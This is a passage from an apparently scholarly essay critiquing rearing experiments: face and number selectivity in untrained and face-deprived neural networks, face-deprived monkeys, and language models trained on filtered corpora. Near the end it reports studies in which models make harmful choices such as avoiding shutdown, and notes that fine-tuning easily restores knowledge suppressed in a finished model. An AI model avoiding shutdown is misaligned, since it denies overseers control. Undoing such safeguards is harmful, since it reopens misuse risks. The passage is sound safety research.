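AlexNet's first five layers are convolutional, meaning they each apply a set of filters (small tables of weights) at every position in the picture. The fifth layer has 256 filters and 13 × 13 positions, for a total of 43,264 units. The 169 units that share a filter form a channel.

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave this network random weights and didn't train it. They showed it 200 greyscale pictures in each of six categories: faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to any other category, at a significance level of 0.001. Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 units, or 0.6 percent, were face-selective.

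Testing 43,264 units will produce some false positives, but not this many. If no unit had any preference, about 22 would pass a single comparison in the right direction at this significance level, and far fewer would pass all five.

Several checks make the result more convincing. The team matched the categories for brightness, contrast, size and position. The selected units also preferred four sets of faces that had not been used to select them. They responded less to pictures that kept the texture of a face but destroyed its layout, and less to upside-down faces. Psychologists call this weaker response to upside-down faces the inversion effect and regard it as a sign that people process faces differently from other objects. A classifier trained on the responses of the face-selective units could distinguish new faces from other pictures about as well as one that used the whole layer.

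These controls rule out chance and brightness, but they provide less evidence about whether the units are specifically related to faces. A classifier that used only the units selective for other categories detected faces about equally well. In one network with unusually many face-selective units, 465 units preferred faces and 772 preferred horns, yet the horn units would not be taken as evidence of an innate horn detector. The team also tested the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found selective units for 39 of them, including gazanias, a kind of flower. Categories whose pictures produced similar responses in the fifth layer tended to have more selective units (correlation 0.59).

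Baek and colleagues conclude that faces may not be special, and that random networks can produce units selective for many things with a simple shape. This seems right, and it makes the face-selective units less surprising. A random network of this design responds consistently to simple, regular layouts, such as the front view of a face.

### What training did to the units

The team then trained networks on three versions of ImageNet and searched each for face-selective units again. They measured a unit's selectivity by the difference between its average responses to faces and to other pictures, divided by the typical spread of its responses:

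selectivity = (R̄_face − R̄_other) / √((σ²_face + σ²_other)/2)

For example, a unit that responds with 1.2 to faces and 1.0 to other pictures, with a spread of 0.4 for both, has a selectivity of 0.5. The unit counts below pool the networks of each kind:

| Training data | Face-selective units | Selectivity, compared with untrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,267 | |
| 500 categories without recognizable faces | 2,452 | Lower |
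| Ordinary ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 3,561 | Lower |
| Ordinary ImageNet and a category of faces | 3,585 | Higher |

Training without faces reduced both the number of face-selective units and their selectivity, and a classifier that used these units became worse at detecting faces. Training with a face category also reduced the number of units, but they were more selective and the classifier improved. Baek and colleagues suggest that training sharpens the strongly tuned units and eliminates the weakly tuned ones.

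The ordinary ImageNet photographs in the third row include faces, but none of the labels is "face", and training on them lowered selectivity. Exposure to faces was therefore not enough to make the units more selective. Their selectivity rose only when the training objective also rewarded the network for distinguishing faces from everything else. Some of that gain may reflect familiarity with the added faces, however, because they came from the pictures used elsewhere in the study.

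### Photographs with the faces taken out

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran a second, fuller rearing study in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*. They screened ImageNet's 1,281,167 training photographs with a face-detection program, and then two people checked the pictures separately. The team discarded any picture in which either person saw the face of a human or another primate, or a humanlike figure in a drawing or cartoon. They also dropped categories with too few pictures left, leaving 662,619 photographs in 736 categories. They trained AlexNet on these from random weights and compared it with a ready-made AlexNet trained on the full collection.

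Neither network had an output for faces, so the team replaced the last layers with new classifiers and trained those on pictures that included faces. One classifier was trained to sort pictures into 204 object categories and one face category, and the other to identify 133 people. The team also looked for face-selective channels, whose average response to faces was significantly higher than their response to any of the 204 object categories. The selectivity ratio is a channel's response to faces divided by its highest response to any other category.

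| | Trained without faces | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Faces sorted correctly | 86.5% | 93.9% |
| Individuals identified (chance: 0.75%) | 69.3% | 65.9% |
| Face-selective channels, out of 256 | 2 | 4 |
| Average selectivity ratio | 1.29 | 3.63 |
| Inversion effect | No | Yes |

The network mostly kept its ability to handle faces, but its selectivity for them became much weaker. Five more networks trained without faces each developed one or two face-selective channels, so the first result was not due to chance. A newer architecture, ResNet-18, gave similar accuracies, 92.9 against 96.0 percent for sorting faces and 65.3 against 59.8 percent for identifying individuals.

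The face-deprived networks were better than the ordinary ones at identifying people. Xu and colleagues explain that the ordinary network represents faces as more similar to one another, which helps to separate them from objects but makes it harder to tell two people apart. This explanation is plausible, and the difference went the same way in both architectures. But the accuracy for each condition and architecture comes from a single network, so some of the difference may be due to the random seed.

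The classifiers are a larger problem, because the one that identified individuals was itself trained on 33,250 pictures of faces. Its first layer alone connects 43,264 inputs to 4,096 outputs, which takes about 177 million weights, while the whole of AlexNet has about 60 million. The accuracy of 69.3 percent therefore shows that the filtered network's fifth layer preserves enough detail to tell people apart and that a large classifier can learn to use it, but not that the network had learned to recognize anyone. The team didn't report results for the same classifier on top of random layers, which would have shown how much of the 69.3 percent depended on the network's training.

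The ordinary network was also trained on nearly twice as many photographs and 264 more categories than the face-deprived one, and this, rather than the faces, may explain some of the gap between 1.29 and 3.63. Patil's team avoided the problem by making all their corpora the same size. Xu's team could have avoided it by training another network on 662,619 photographs chosen at random from the same 736 categories, with faces left in.

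Finally, the team's rules for removing pictures don't cover the faces of other animals. ImageNet has more than a hundred categories of dogs, and a dog's face also has two eyes above a nose and a mouth. If most of those pictures stayed in, the network had plenty of indirect evidence about faces. A follow-up experiment could remove the animal faces too, and remove the same number of other animal pictures from a control network's training set.

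### Innate wiring or general experience

Baek and colleagues suggest that innate face selectivity could begin with random connections between layers. These connections would be enough to produce a rough preference for faces, which later experience refines. They qualify the word "innate" because the preference may need no genetic programme for faces if random wiring arises without special instructions, though genes may also control how the wiring develops. They add that the early preference may differ from the tuning found in adult animals.

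Xu and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that a network has no genetic predisposition for faces, so if it develops face-selective channels without seeing faces, the channels must come from experience with other objects. Training on objects gives the network many visual features, and some combinations happen to suit faces.

This argument is incomplete because Baek's random networks show that an architecture can favour faces without containing anything specific to them. The absence of a built-in face template therefore doesn't imply that the channels came from experience. But Baek's result doesn't explain Xu's either, since a weak preference in an untrained network may have little to do with what the network can do after training.

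To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to run the same tests on the same architecture before and after training it without faces. Baek's team did this for single units. If experience with other objects created face selectivity, training should have increased the number of face-selective units, but the number fell by more than 40 percent. That counts against Xu's reading for this kind of unit. Neither team made this comparison with Xu's tests. If a classifier on a random AlexNet identified individuals about as well as one on the face-deprived network, general visual experience would have contributed little to that ability. If it did much worse, that experience would have mattered, and the second removal could then show whether animal faces were an important part of it.

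I expect random layers to support rough face detection, but identifying individuals to depend much more on training. Even if a random network succeeds, that would not show which part of its design was responsible. One clue is that Baek found face-selective units to be very rare in the first two layers and much more common in the last three.

Baek's untrained networks showed an inversion effect and Xu's face-deprived network did not, but this difference may come from how the two teams tested for it. Baek's units each cover one position, and the team selected them with upright faces. Turning a face over moves the eyes away from where the unit responded to them, and a unit selected with upright chairs might well show the same effect. Xu's team measured whole channels, which combine all positions. We can't tell from the inversion effect whether the two networks process faces differently unless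 someone measures both in the same way.

### Units that seem to count

A similar dispute about number-selective units had already shown that findings can depend heavily on the test used. In 2019 Nasr and colleagues trained a network to recognize objects and then showed it pictures of 1 to 30 dots. They reported that 9.6 percent of the 37,632 units in its last convolutional layer were selective for number, and that these units' responses resembled those of neurons in monkeys.

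Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the analysis on an untrained copy of the network, and 12.8 percent of its units passed. They then increased the number of test pictures from the seven that Nasr's team had used for each combination of number and picture type. With 20 pictures per combination, only about 2 percent of the trained network's units passed, and with 80, none did. They concluded that the original finding was an artefact of testing many units with too few pictures.

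Their results are important, but this explanation can't be quite right. A unit qualified if its response varied significantly with the number of dots and showed no significant effect of picture type (such as whether the dots varied in size or covered a constant area), either alone or in combination with number. If the units had no real sensitivity to number, about 1 percent would pass by chance at the 0.01 significance level however many pictures were used, so the share would not start at 9.6 percent or fall to zero.

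The second requirement explains the fall, because a small effect of picture type is easier to detect with more pictures. An effect one standard error from zero with seven pictures would be about 3.4 standard errors from zero with 80, well past the cut-off. So the units probably do respond to number, but few if any represent it independently of size, area or shape.

Units can meet this strict requirement. When Zhang and Wu trained the same architecture to count dots, 68 percent of its units passed, and about 60 percent still passed with 100 pictures per combination. Even so, the network's accuracy fell from 95.6 to 64.2 percent when the objects' sizes varied 50 percent more than in training. A unit can therefore pass a demanding statistical test on one set of pictures without representing number in a general way.

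In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) also reported such units without training, but they made their "untrained" AlexNet by shuffling the weights of a trained one. Shuffling destroys the learned filters but keeps the overall distribution of weights that training produced, so it is a less pure baseline than fresh random weights.

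Two more recent studies tested how useful number-selective units are. Truong et al. (2024), in *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept only the units that mattered most for explaining behaviour and found that the supposed number detectors were not critical to the layer's overall representation of number. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) compared an untrained AlexNet with one trained on ImageNet. Both had number-selective units, and on basic quantity comparisons the untrained network scored between 79.5 and 84.7 percent, at most 6.4 points behind the trained one. But when the networks had to compare proportions and cues to quantity conflicted, the untrained network fell to near chance while the trained one stayed above chance.

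This last result suggests that the untrained network's "number sense" is a response to quantities that usually increase with number, and that it fails when those quantities indicate the wrong answer. The ordinary network had learned from natural photographs to separate number from these quantities to some extent, although nobody had trained it to count.

### How selective a face feature must be

Nobody has tested the face units of untrained networks as rigorously. The closest test is Baek's comparison with scrambled and textured faces, which shows that the units respond to an arrangement and not just to eyes or skin, but doesn't show that the arrangement has to be a face. Objects in which people see faces, such as some electrical sockets, would be a better test. *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) used pictures of this kind, but its criterion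 was lenient. It counted a unit as a face unit if it correlated with the right answer at a significance level of 0.05, and it doesn't mention correcting for the number of units. Without that correction, about one in twenty unrelated units would pass by chance.

Baek's criterion is stricter, but it tests whether a unit's preference is statistically significant, not whether it is strong. With 200 pictures in each category, a unit can pass even if a random face excites it more than a random chair in only 60 percent of pairs, where 50 percent would mean no preference. With more pictures, even weaker preferences would pass. A search through tens of thousands of units will probably find some that meet such a threshold for many categories, as it did for horns.

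One or two face-selective channels per network is not obviously more than an arbitrary category would get, even under Xu's apparently tougher criterion, which required a channel to respond more to faces than to 204 kinds of object. The layer has 256 channels and the test had 205 categories, so if each channel responded most to a random category, the average category would have 1.25 channels. Some of those would fail the significance test, and in practice a few categories probably have many channels each. Researchers should count the channels for the other 204 categories before calling this a face module.

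A face-selective unit need not respond only to faces. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) describes disagreement about how selective network units are, with some researchers reporting units that respond to a single category, others reporting looser "object detectors", and others stressing patterns spread over many units. In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues found that macaque face cells, which set the standard for face selectivity, also respond to other objects to varying degrees, and that these responses predict how strongly a cell prefers faces.

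Baek's team found that their units were on average about as selective as face cells in monkeys, but units and cells with the same selectivity index can behave quite differently. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) reports that cells in macaque face patches, which are clusters of face-selective neurons, first respond to any object and then switch to particular facial features, such as the distance between the eyes. Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?* gives a time of roughly 20 milliseconds for the switch. A unit in AlexNet can't switch in this way because it gives one fixed response to each picture, and an average over a cell's whole response doesn't show this difference.

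The evidence so far shows that the units in random networks respond more strongly to faces than to the other pictures in the test. Calling this preference a face feature goes beyond that evidence. A random network also does not use the preference, because its output is meaningless until someone trains a classifier on it. The case for a face feature is stronger in the face-deprived network, whose responses retain enough information to identify 133 people. However, that information is spread over the layer, and nobody has shown that the two face-selective channels carry it. Researchers could test this by silencing those channels and measuring whether identification accuracy falls more than when they silence two others.

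### Monkeys raised without faces

The results of experiments with monkeys also depend on the criterion. For *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) raised infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months without letting them see a face. When first tested with photographs, the monkeys preferred human and monkey faces to other things and could tell individual faces apart. Sugita then let each monkey see either human or monkey faces for a month. The monkeys soon told apart only faces of the species they had seen, and they had great difficulty regaining the ability with faces of the other species. These results suggest that monkeys have an early ability to process faces, which experience then narrows.

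*Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) reached a different conclusion from brain scans. The researchers raised three macaques by hand, wearing welders' masks to hide their own faces, and gave them toys, moving furry surrogates and the sounds and smells of other monkeys. Normally raised macaques had stable face patches by about 200 days. The face-deprived macaques had weak, variable or no face-selective areas, but they developed areas for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places. Their hand areas were if anything larger than normal, averaging 311 hand-selective points in the scan, compared with 202 in normally raised macaques. When free to look anywhere in a picture, the deprived macaques looked more at hands than at faces, while normally raised ones looked more at faces.

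Arcaro and colleagues also dispute Sugita's behavioural findings. They point out that face preference and face discrimination were statistically significant in his control monkeys but not in the deprived ones. This weakens the case for an innate ability, but non-significant results in a few animals don't show that the ability was absent. *Face processing in animal models*, a 2024 review, still treats Sugita's monkeys as evidence for a hard-wired early representation of faces.

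Baek's test and Arcaro's could lead to opposite conclusions about the same brain. A face patch contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. If 0.6 percent of the neurons in a region preferred faces and were scattered among the rest, a scanner would probably detect no patch, and the experimenter would report that face selectivity had been lost. An experimenter who tested thousands of neurons individually would report that it had survived. Arcaro and Livingstone (2024) mention such a difference in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*. In normally raised macaques, researchers have found face-selective neurons at five and a half weeks but no face patches until months later. Arcaro and Livingstone suggest that the early neurons respond to round or concentric shapes, which are found in both clocks and faces. This is close to Baek's finding that random networks favour simple shapes.

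Critics of the 2017 experiment suggested that the monkeys had an innate face area that deteriorated because they never used it. Arcaro and colleagues reply that nobody has found such an area at birth and that the hypothesis has become almost impossible to refute. In *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017) found that normally raised macaques had some organization at one month, but that face patches emerged over the first year. This supports the reply for patches. But a weaker preference can deteriorate, as it did in Baek's networks, where face-selective units were present before training and became fewer and less selective when the training photographs had no faces.

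In *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity*, people blind from birth explored 3D-printed faces with their hands, and part of the region that responds to faces in sighted people responded selectively to them. This shows that the region can become selective without sight, but it leaves open whether the selectivity is innate. Blind people can still experience faces by touching their own and other people's, much as Gottlieb's isolated ducklings could still hear themselves.

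Later exposure to faces did not make the deprived monkeys' brains normal. In *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning*, Sharma and Livingstone (2025) recorded from neurons in three monkeys that had seen faces for two, three or five years after their deprivation ended. The monkey with five years of exposure no longer preferred to look at hands. But in all three monkeys, the neurons responded to a mixture of faces and hands and showed no significant tuning to identity or expression. Sharma and Livingstone write that the neurons never developed normal face selectivity. An abstract by Sharma et al., apparently about the same animals, reports that deprived monkeys acquired face selectivity after exposure, though mixed with selectivity for hands. The two descriptions are compatible, and whether the monkeys acquired a face feature depends on whether such a feature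 may also respond to hands.

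## What it shows when a feature weakens or disappears

The monkeys raised without faces may have failed to develop normal face patches because seeing faces teaches the brain to process them, or because the deprivation also removed something else the brain needed. Lorenz's warning about "building stones" concerns the second possibility, which applies to networks too. An experimenter who deletes text to withhold one piece of information may also deprive the network of something else it needs.

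### Four explanations for a loss

Suppose a network trained on a full corpus gets 90 percent of the minimal pairs for a construction right, and a network trained without that construction gets 55 percent. The drop suggests that the network needed the removed sentences, at least at this scale. A larger network, or the same one trained on more text, might have learned the construction from indirect evidence.

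The feature may also weaken or disappear because the filter removed more than the evidence for it. Deleting whole sentences removes their other words and constructions too, and deleting many sentences leaves the network less text to learn from. Or the network may have the feature but the test doesn't detect it, perhaps because the test sentences contain a word the network hasn't learned.

To test whether the loss depends on scale, researchers can repeat the experiment with larger networks and corpora. Other controls help to separate the remaining explanations:

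| Explanation of the loss | Remove the same amount of other text instead | Put back a few of the removed examples | Use a different test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network lacked direct evidence | No loss | Ability largely returns | Still lost |
| The network had too little text | Similar loss | Still lost | Still lost |
| A building stone went too | No loss | Still lost | Still lost |
| The test fails to draw the feature out | No loss | Unclear | Ability appears |

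Putting examples back is the most informative of these controls when the score recovers. If restoring 1 percent of the removed sentences raises the score from 55 to 85 percent, the other material in those sentences can hardly have mattered, because 99 percent of it is still missing. If the score doesn't recover, the result is harder to interpret, because the network might need thousands of examples. It is therefore better to restore them in steps. Experimenters can also avoid much of the problem by editing sentences instead of deleting them, as Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld did when they removed the extra modifiers from noun phrases and kept the rest.

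### Four constructions at four budgets

Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each budget and each of four constructions, they trained another network without the sentences that contained the construction:

- Reflexives: The boy hurt himself/*herself.
- Negative polarity items: I'm not playing anymore/*I'm playing anymore.
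- Quantifiers after "there": There are few/*all cars.
- Wh-islands: Which girls ran?/*Which ran girls?

These are the accuracies, in percent, with the full data and after filtering:

| | 68M tokens | 130M | 1.3B | 5.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 58 → 62 | 60 → 57 | 75 → 31 | 75 → 50 |
| Negative polarity items | 34 → 18 | 41 → 26 | 73 → 46 | 86 → 54 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 92 → 69 | 97 → 88 | 98 → 93 | 98 → 91 |
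| Wh-islands | 22 → 13 | 22 → 20 | 39 → 28 | 59 → 45 |

At the two larger token budgets, filtering pushed accuracy to about chance or below for every construction except quantifiers after "there". Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that filtering lowers accuracy more as the budget grows. This is broadly true, but partly because accuracy was already low at the smaller budgets. With 68 or 130 million tokens, even networks trained on unfiltered data scored below chance on two of the four constructions.

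The trend reverses for quantifiers after "there", the only construction that the full-data networks had mastered at every budget. Filtering lowered accuracy by 23 points at the smallest budget and 7 at the largest. Perhaps a larger corpus contains enough indirect evidence that the network no longer needs the removed sentences. Or the networks may have learned from examples that were never removed. In a hand check of 100 candidate sentences, the filter caught only 78 percent of the real examples, and a larger corpus contains more missed ones. Sindlinger and colleagues favour this second explanation, but the filter for wh-islands caught just 62 percent, and accuracy on wh-islands still fell below chance. Many of the missed sentences were also garbled, for example without spaces between words, and may have taught the networks little.

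### Words the networks had never seen

Filtering lowered the networks' scores in Patil's experiments by only about five points on average. Much of the difference between this result and Sindlinger's probably comes from the filters. When Patil's team removed sentences with "ever" after "only", other sentences in the training data still contained "ever". Sindlinger's team found that their grammatical filters missed too many reflexives and negative polarity items, so they deleted every sentence that contained one of these words. Their filtered training data therefore had no examples of "himself" or "anymore".

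No learner could know that "anymore" needs a negation without having met the word. The loss of this feature shows only that a network has to see a word to learn how to use it, not that it needs direct evidence for a grammatical rule. By contrast, when Jumelet's team removed such words after adverbs like "rarely" but left them elsewhere, accuracy fell only slightly. Sindlinger and colleagues also chose constructions that depend on particular words or rare types of sentence, which networks are less likely to learn from similar constructions.

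The remaining accuracy is also hard to interpret when the network hasn't learned the word. "Anymore" appears in both sentences of its pair, so a network that hasn't learned it has to rank the sentences on other grounds, such as whether negation is likely in that sentence. The scoring also penalises the correct sentence for containing "not", because each extra word lowers a sentence's total probability. When the researchers divided the scores by sentence length, the filtered network with the largest budget scored 91 percent instead of 54, and the full-data network 99 instead of 86. They warn that this correction favours the longer sentence. The loss is therefore 32 points with the original scoring and 8 with the corrected scoring, on a test with only 100 pairs.

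Filtering raised accuracy on BLiMP's tests of negative polarity items from 47 to 63 percent with 130 million tokens. In some of the test pairs, such as "Many skateboards also/*ever roll", the wrong sentence contains "ever", so a network that has never seen the word gives that sentence a very low probability and gets the pair right. Sindlinger's team noticed this and used other pairs for their main results. An experimenter who relied on BLiMP might have reported that the ability survived filtering.

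The experiment lacked a control network trained on a corpus with the same amount of other text removed, and each network was trained only once. These gaps matter less for a fall from 75 to 31 percent than for a fall from 98 to 91. To learn more about the rules themselves, researchers could restore the missing words in some environments and test the networks on others.

### Reading a partial drop

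When a filtered network loses only part of an ability, a rough measure of how much it kept is

share kept = (filtered − baseline) / (full − baseline)

where the baseline is the score of a network without the ability. For quantifiers after "there" with 5.6 billion tokens, this gives (91.3 − 50)/(98.1 − 50) = 0.86. With 68 million tokens, it gives 0.44. The formula is only as good as the baseline, and for "anymore" we don't know what a network without the ability would score, since the answer depends on how we treat sentence length.

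It also helps to count which answers changed:

| | Right in both networks | Lost after filtering | Gained after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there", 5.6B tokens | 912 | 69 | 1 |
| Reflexives, 68M tokens | 305 | 276 | 312 |
| Facts, trained on Wikipedia | 398 | 261 | 158 |

The top row shows a clear partial loss, because almost every change is for the worse. For reflexives, accuracy rose slightly, but 588 of the 1,000 answers changed, compared with about 481 expected from two networks with these accuracies and unrelated answers. The two networks evidently reached their answers in different ways, so their similar average accuracy is no evidence that an ability survived.

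The facts in the last row are statements such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland." Sindlinger and colleagues put each fact in three different wordings and counted it as learned only if the network ranked the right answer above all other candidates in all three. For each fact that the full-data network had learned, they deleted the sentences that mentioned both entities. If an entity was fairly rare, they also deleted the sentences that mentioned it without the other. In total, they removed 1.2 percent of Wikipedia's sentences.

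Accuracy for the Wikipedia network fell by 3.2 points, from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. A network trained on 5.6 billion tokens of other text lost 3.7 points, and one trained on 1.3 billion lost 9.1. The full-data Wikipedia network had learned only 659 of the tested facts, and the filtered network got 261 of those wrong, or 40 percent. Its overall accuracy fell much less because it also correctly answered some questions that the full-data network had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing one fact can help the network with others. For example, if it no longer treats Warsaw as a likely capital, it may correctly answer Prague for the Czech Republic.

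But the 40 percent is probably too high. The experimenters removed the evidence only for facts that the full-data network got right, and it must have got some of those right by luck. A second network trained on the same full corpus would miss some of them too. If it missed 150 of the 659, only about 111 of the 261 losses would be due to the filter. Training that second network is the most important missing control.

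Some of the surviving facts may rest on sentences the filter left in. In the Wikipedia network, 66 percent of the ten most influential sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its entities, and 19 percent mentioned both. The team also used the filtered constructions to test influence functions. Up to 86 percent of the top ten sentences contained the target for quantifiers after "there", but only 30 percent did for reflexives. A plain keyword search found reflexives every time.

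### When the gap widens with scale

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a more regular effect of scale when they removed medical text from the training data of networks with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They estimated how little training computation an unfiltered network would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. By this measure, removing whole documents made the largest networks about 30 times less efficient at learning medicine, and removing individual medical tokens made them more than 7,000 times less efficient. Both figures were lower for smaller networks.

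Larger filtered networks still predicted medical text better than smaller ones, but they improved more slowly with size than the unfiltered networks, which had medical text to learn from, so the gap grew. The gap can shrink instead if the remaining data are enough for a network to master the task. Accuracy on minimal pairs can't exceed 100 percent, so a full-data network already near that score has little room to extend its lead.

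Comparing the removal of documents with the removal of tokens helps with the building-stones problem. Deleting a whole medical document may also remove ordinary biology. Removing only the medical tokens weakened the network's performance on medicine just as much, but did less harm to its prediction of biology papers. At least some of the damage from deleting documents therefore came from losing material that the experimenters wanted to keep. Researchers who delete whole sentences or documents should also measure a neighbouring ability, as was done here with biology.

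### Scarce examples or a limited architecture

Networks also do badly on some constructions that nobody has filtered out. The cause could be a lack of examples or a limitation of the architecture. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) tested this in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* by adding examples, much as the restoration control does. They trained a small GPT-2 on 100 million tokens of web text and picked the nine types of BLiMP pair on which it did worst, all below chance. For each type, they replaced 1 percent of the corpus with artificial documents containing about 3,000 examples of the construction in total. As a control, they added the same amount of artificial text that didn't target any construction.

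Scores rose on eight of the nine types. On pairs like "It's herself who Karen criticized/*criticized Karen", accuracy rose from 37 to 79 percent, while Llama-3 70B, a far larger network trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scored 50. About 30 examples raised the smaller network's accuracy to 72 percent, although it saw each example repeatedly because it went through the corpus 20 times. The control text raised accuracy only to 45 percent. The architecture could clearly learn the preference in this construction, and the network had only lacked the evidence for it.

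Renduchintala and Bhatia's conclusion that scarce data are the main obstacle for all eight types is too strong. Two types stayed below chance, at 41 and 44 percent, and two others reached only 52. A rise from 23 to 52 percent shows only that the network stopped preferring the wrong sentence, which it could do without learning the right rule. The artificial sentences also followed the same grammatical templates as the test, so the network may have learned the template instead of the rule. Some scores also changed a good deal for unrelated reasons. For example, the control text lowered one from 23 to 13 percent.

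The type that didn't improve is the reflexive test that Sindlinger's team used. Its score stayed between 46 and 50 percent however many examples the researchers added. They suggest the network may need many more examples or a stronger bias. But Sindlinger's network of nearly the same design reached 75 percent after training on 1.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, so the architecture doesn't prevent a better score. The two experiments used different corpora and tokenizers, and Sindlinger's figure falls to 63 percent when corrected for length. Still, a network that fails to learn from added examples may be missing something that only a larger body of other text provides.

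### A network with an elementary education

When a filter removes many topics at once, it is harder to tell which missing material caused a loss. For *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 5 billion weights on 88 billion tokens of web text, after trying to remove everything that American schools teach after fifth grade, when children are about 11. They also trained a control network of the same design on unfiltered text. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, the filtered network answered that it "is a cat with two faces".

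The two networks did about equally well on elementary mathematics, so filtering probably did not damage the network's general ability to read a problem or calculate. The gap widened gradually over the higher grades. In sixth and seventh grade, where many problems still resemble elementary arithmetic, larger filtered networks did somewhat better than smaller ones. On eighth-grade problems, filtered networks with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion weights all did very badly. Networks of these sizes therefore needed the removed material to solve eighth-grade problems, though the experiment can't show whether a much larger network would need it too.

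Li and colleagues also tried to draw out a hidden ability:

- They gave the network 1,024 attempts at each problem. It still solved fewer than half as many eighth-grade problems as the control.
- They put worked examples or explanations in the prompt. Neither helped beyond fifth grade.
- They trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. This helped on elementary problems but only slightly on harder ones, even when the training included harder problems.

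Together, these results make it unlikely that the network had the ability but the test missed it. The reinforcement learning result is the weakest evidence of the three, because a network that almost never finds a correct solution gets little reward to learn from. Reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for restoring advanced mathematics to the original corpus.

We also can't tell which part of the removed text the network needed. The filter was deliberately strict. In a test collection with known grade levels, it kept almost no advanced passages but also only about 35 percent of the elementary ones, and it tended to discard the longer passages with harder words. The network may fail at eighth-grade algebra because its training data contained no algebra, or partly because the data contained few long, difficult texts. Training one network with long texts restored but no advanced mathematics,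 and another with only the advanced mathematics restored, would separate these explanations.

### Missing knowledge or hidden knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning things that could help someone misuse biology. A finished model can be trained to withhold such knowledge, but that training is easy to undo if anyone can download the model's weights. The team therefore removed text about hazardous topics in biology before training networks with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They replaced the removed documents with others that kept the corpus the same size and the share of scientific text similar. General abilities showed no clear decline, which counts against explaining the loss of hazardous knowledge by a lack of text or a missing prerequisite ability.

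The results depended heavily on the choice of test. On the standard four-option test, the unfiltered network scored about 50 percent, but always choosing the longest answer would score 46. A network that had lost all the relevant knowledge could therefore appear to have kept most of it. O'Brien and colleagues set aside questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate test, they had the networks score each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered networks fell to chance.

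The team then tested whether the knowledge was missing from the filtered networks or only hidden. When given a passage that contained the answer, these networks answered well, so filtering had not destroyed the abilities needed to use the information. Further training on up to about 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text restored only a limited amount of the knowledge. When the team had instead suppressed the knowledge in a finished network, a little further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly restored it. Unrelated text can't teach the missing facts, so the suppressed network must still have contained them, whereas the team found no sign of them in the filtered networks.

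### Choices about AI

Filtering may work differently when it targets a tendency instead of knowledge. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models behave worse because they were trained on so much text about badly behaved AI. They trained a network on data with most text about AI removed and compared it with the unfiltered network from O'Brien's study. The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation where an AI system has one acceptable and one harmful choice, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown.

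On the main set of questions, the unfiltered network made the harmful choice 45 percent of the time, and the filtered network, which was trained on less text about AI, made it 31 percent of the time. On a second set, the rates were 40 and 22 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the filtered network's choices were further from random. This result is unlike the loss of an ability, which usually moves a score towards chance.

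The remaining 31 percent could come from leftover text about AI or from text about people, who also lie, seek power and try to keep their jobs. Asking the same questions about a human assistant would help distinguish between these sources. If the filtered network chose the harmful action just as often for the human assistant, it could probably learn to make that choice without text about AI.

The comparison also lacks a control for the topic of the removed text. The filter flagged 9.3 percent of the main training data, and the team replaced it with repeated documents. This kept the corpus the same size but left less text about technology and science fiction overall. Removing the same amount of text about another technical subject would show how much of the 14-point difference depends on the removed text being about AI. The team also trained only one network per condition, and their error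 bars cover different wordings of the questions, not different training runs.

Adding text had a larger effect than removing it. Harmful choices fell to 9 percent when about 1 percent of the data consisted of artificial stories and articles about AI systems that make the acceptable choice. They fell to 6 percent on the second set of questions, for which the team had written no such documents. Many of the added documents describe an AI system that considers the harmful action and rejects it, a situation that almost never appeared in the filtered network's training data.

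O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, and less well for tendencies that don't require it. The results of Tice and colleagues fit this, since the tendency weakened but didn't disappear. They also found that a network trained on extra documents about harmful AI made slightly more harmful choices than the unfiltered network at first, but fewer after both received the same training as assistants.

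## Where the comparison with animals holds and where it fails

Filtering a network's training corpus serves the same purpose as raising a fish in a tank without red-bellied rivals. In both cases, the experimenter changes what the learner experiences and keeps the learner the same. Whether or not the feature still develops, the result supports the same conclusions for a network as for a fish, with the same limits.

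Some researchers use networks to draw conclusions about animals. They argue that if a network with random starting weights learns to recognise an object from the views a newborn chick gets, we need not suppose that the chick was born with the ability. This argument depends on how similar the network's experience was to the chick's, and on whether anything built into the network already favoured the ability.

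### What researchers can do with a network

Researchers can keep a complete record of a network's training data. Biologists have no such record of an animal's experience, so they can easily overlook a duckling hearing its own voice or a chick seeing its toes. Any equivalent data for a network is in the record. Researchers may still fail to recognise it as relevant, but they can search for it, remove it and train the network again.

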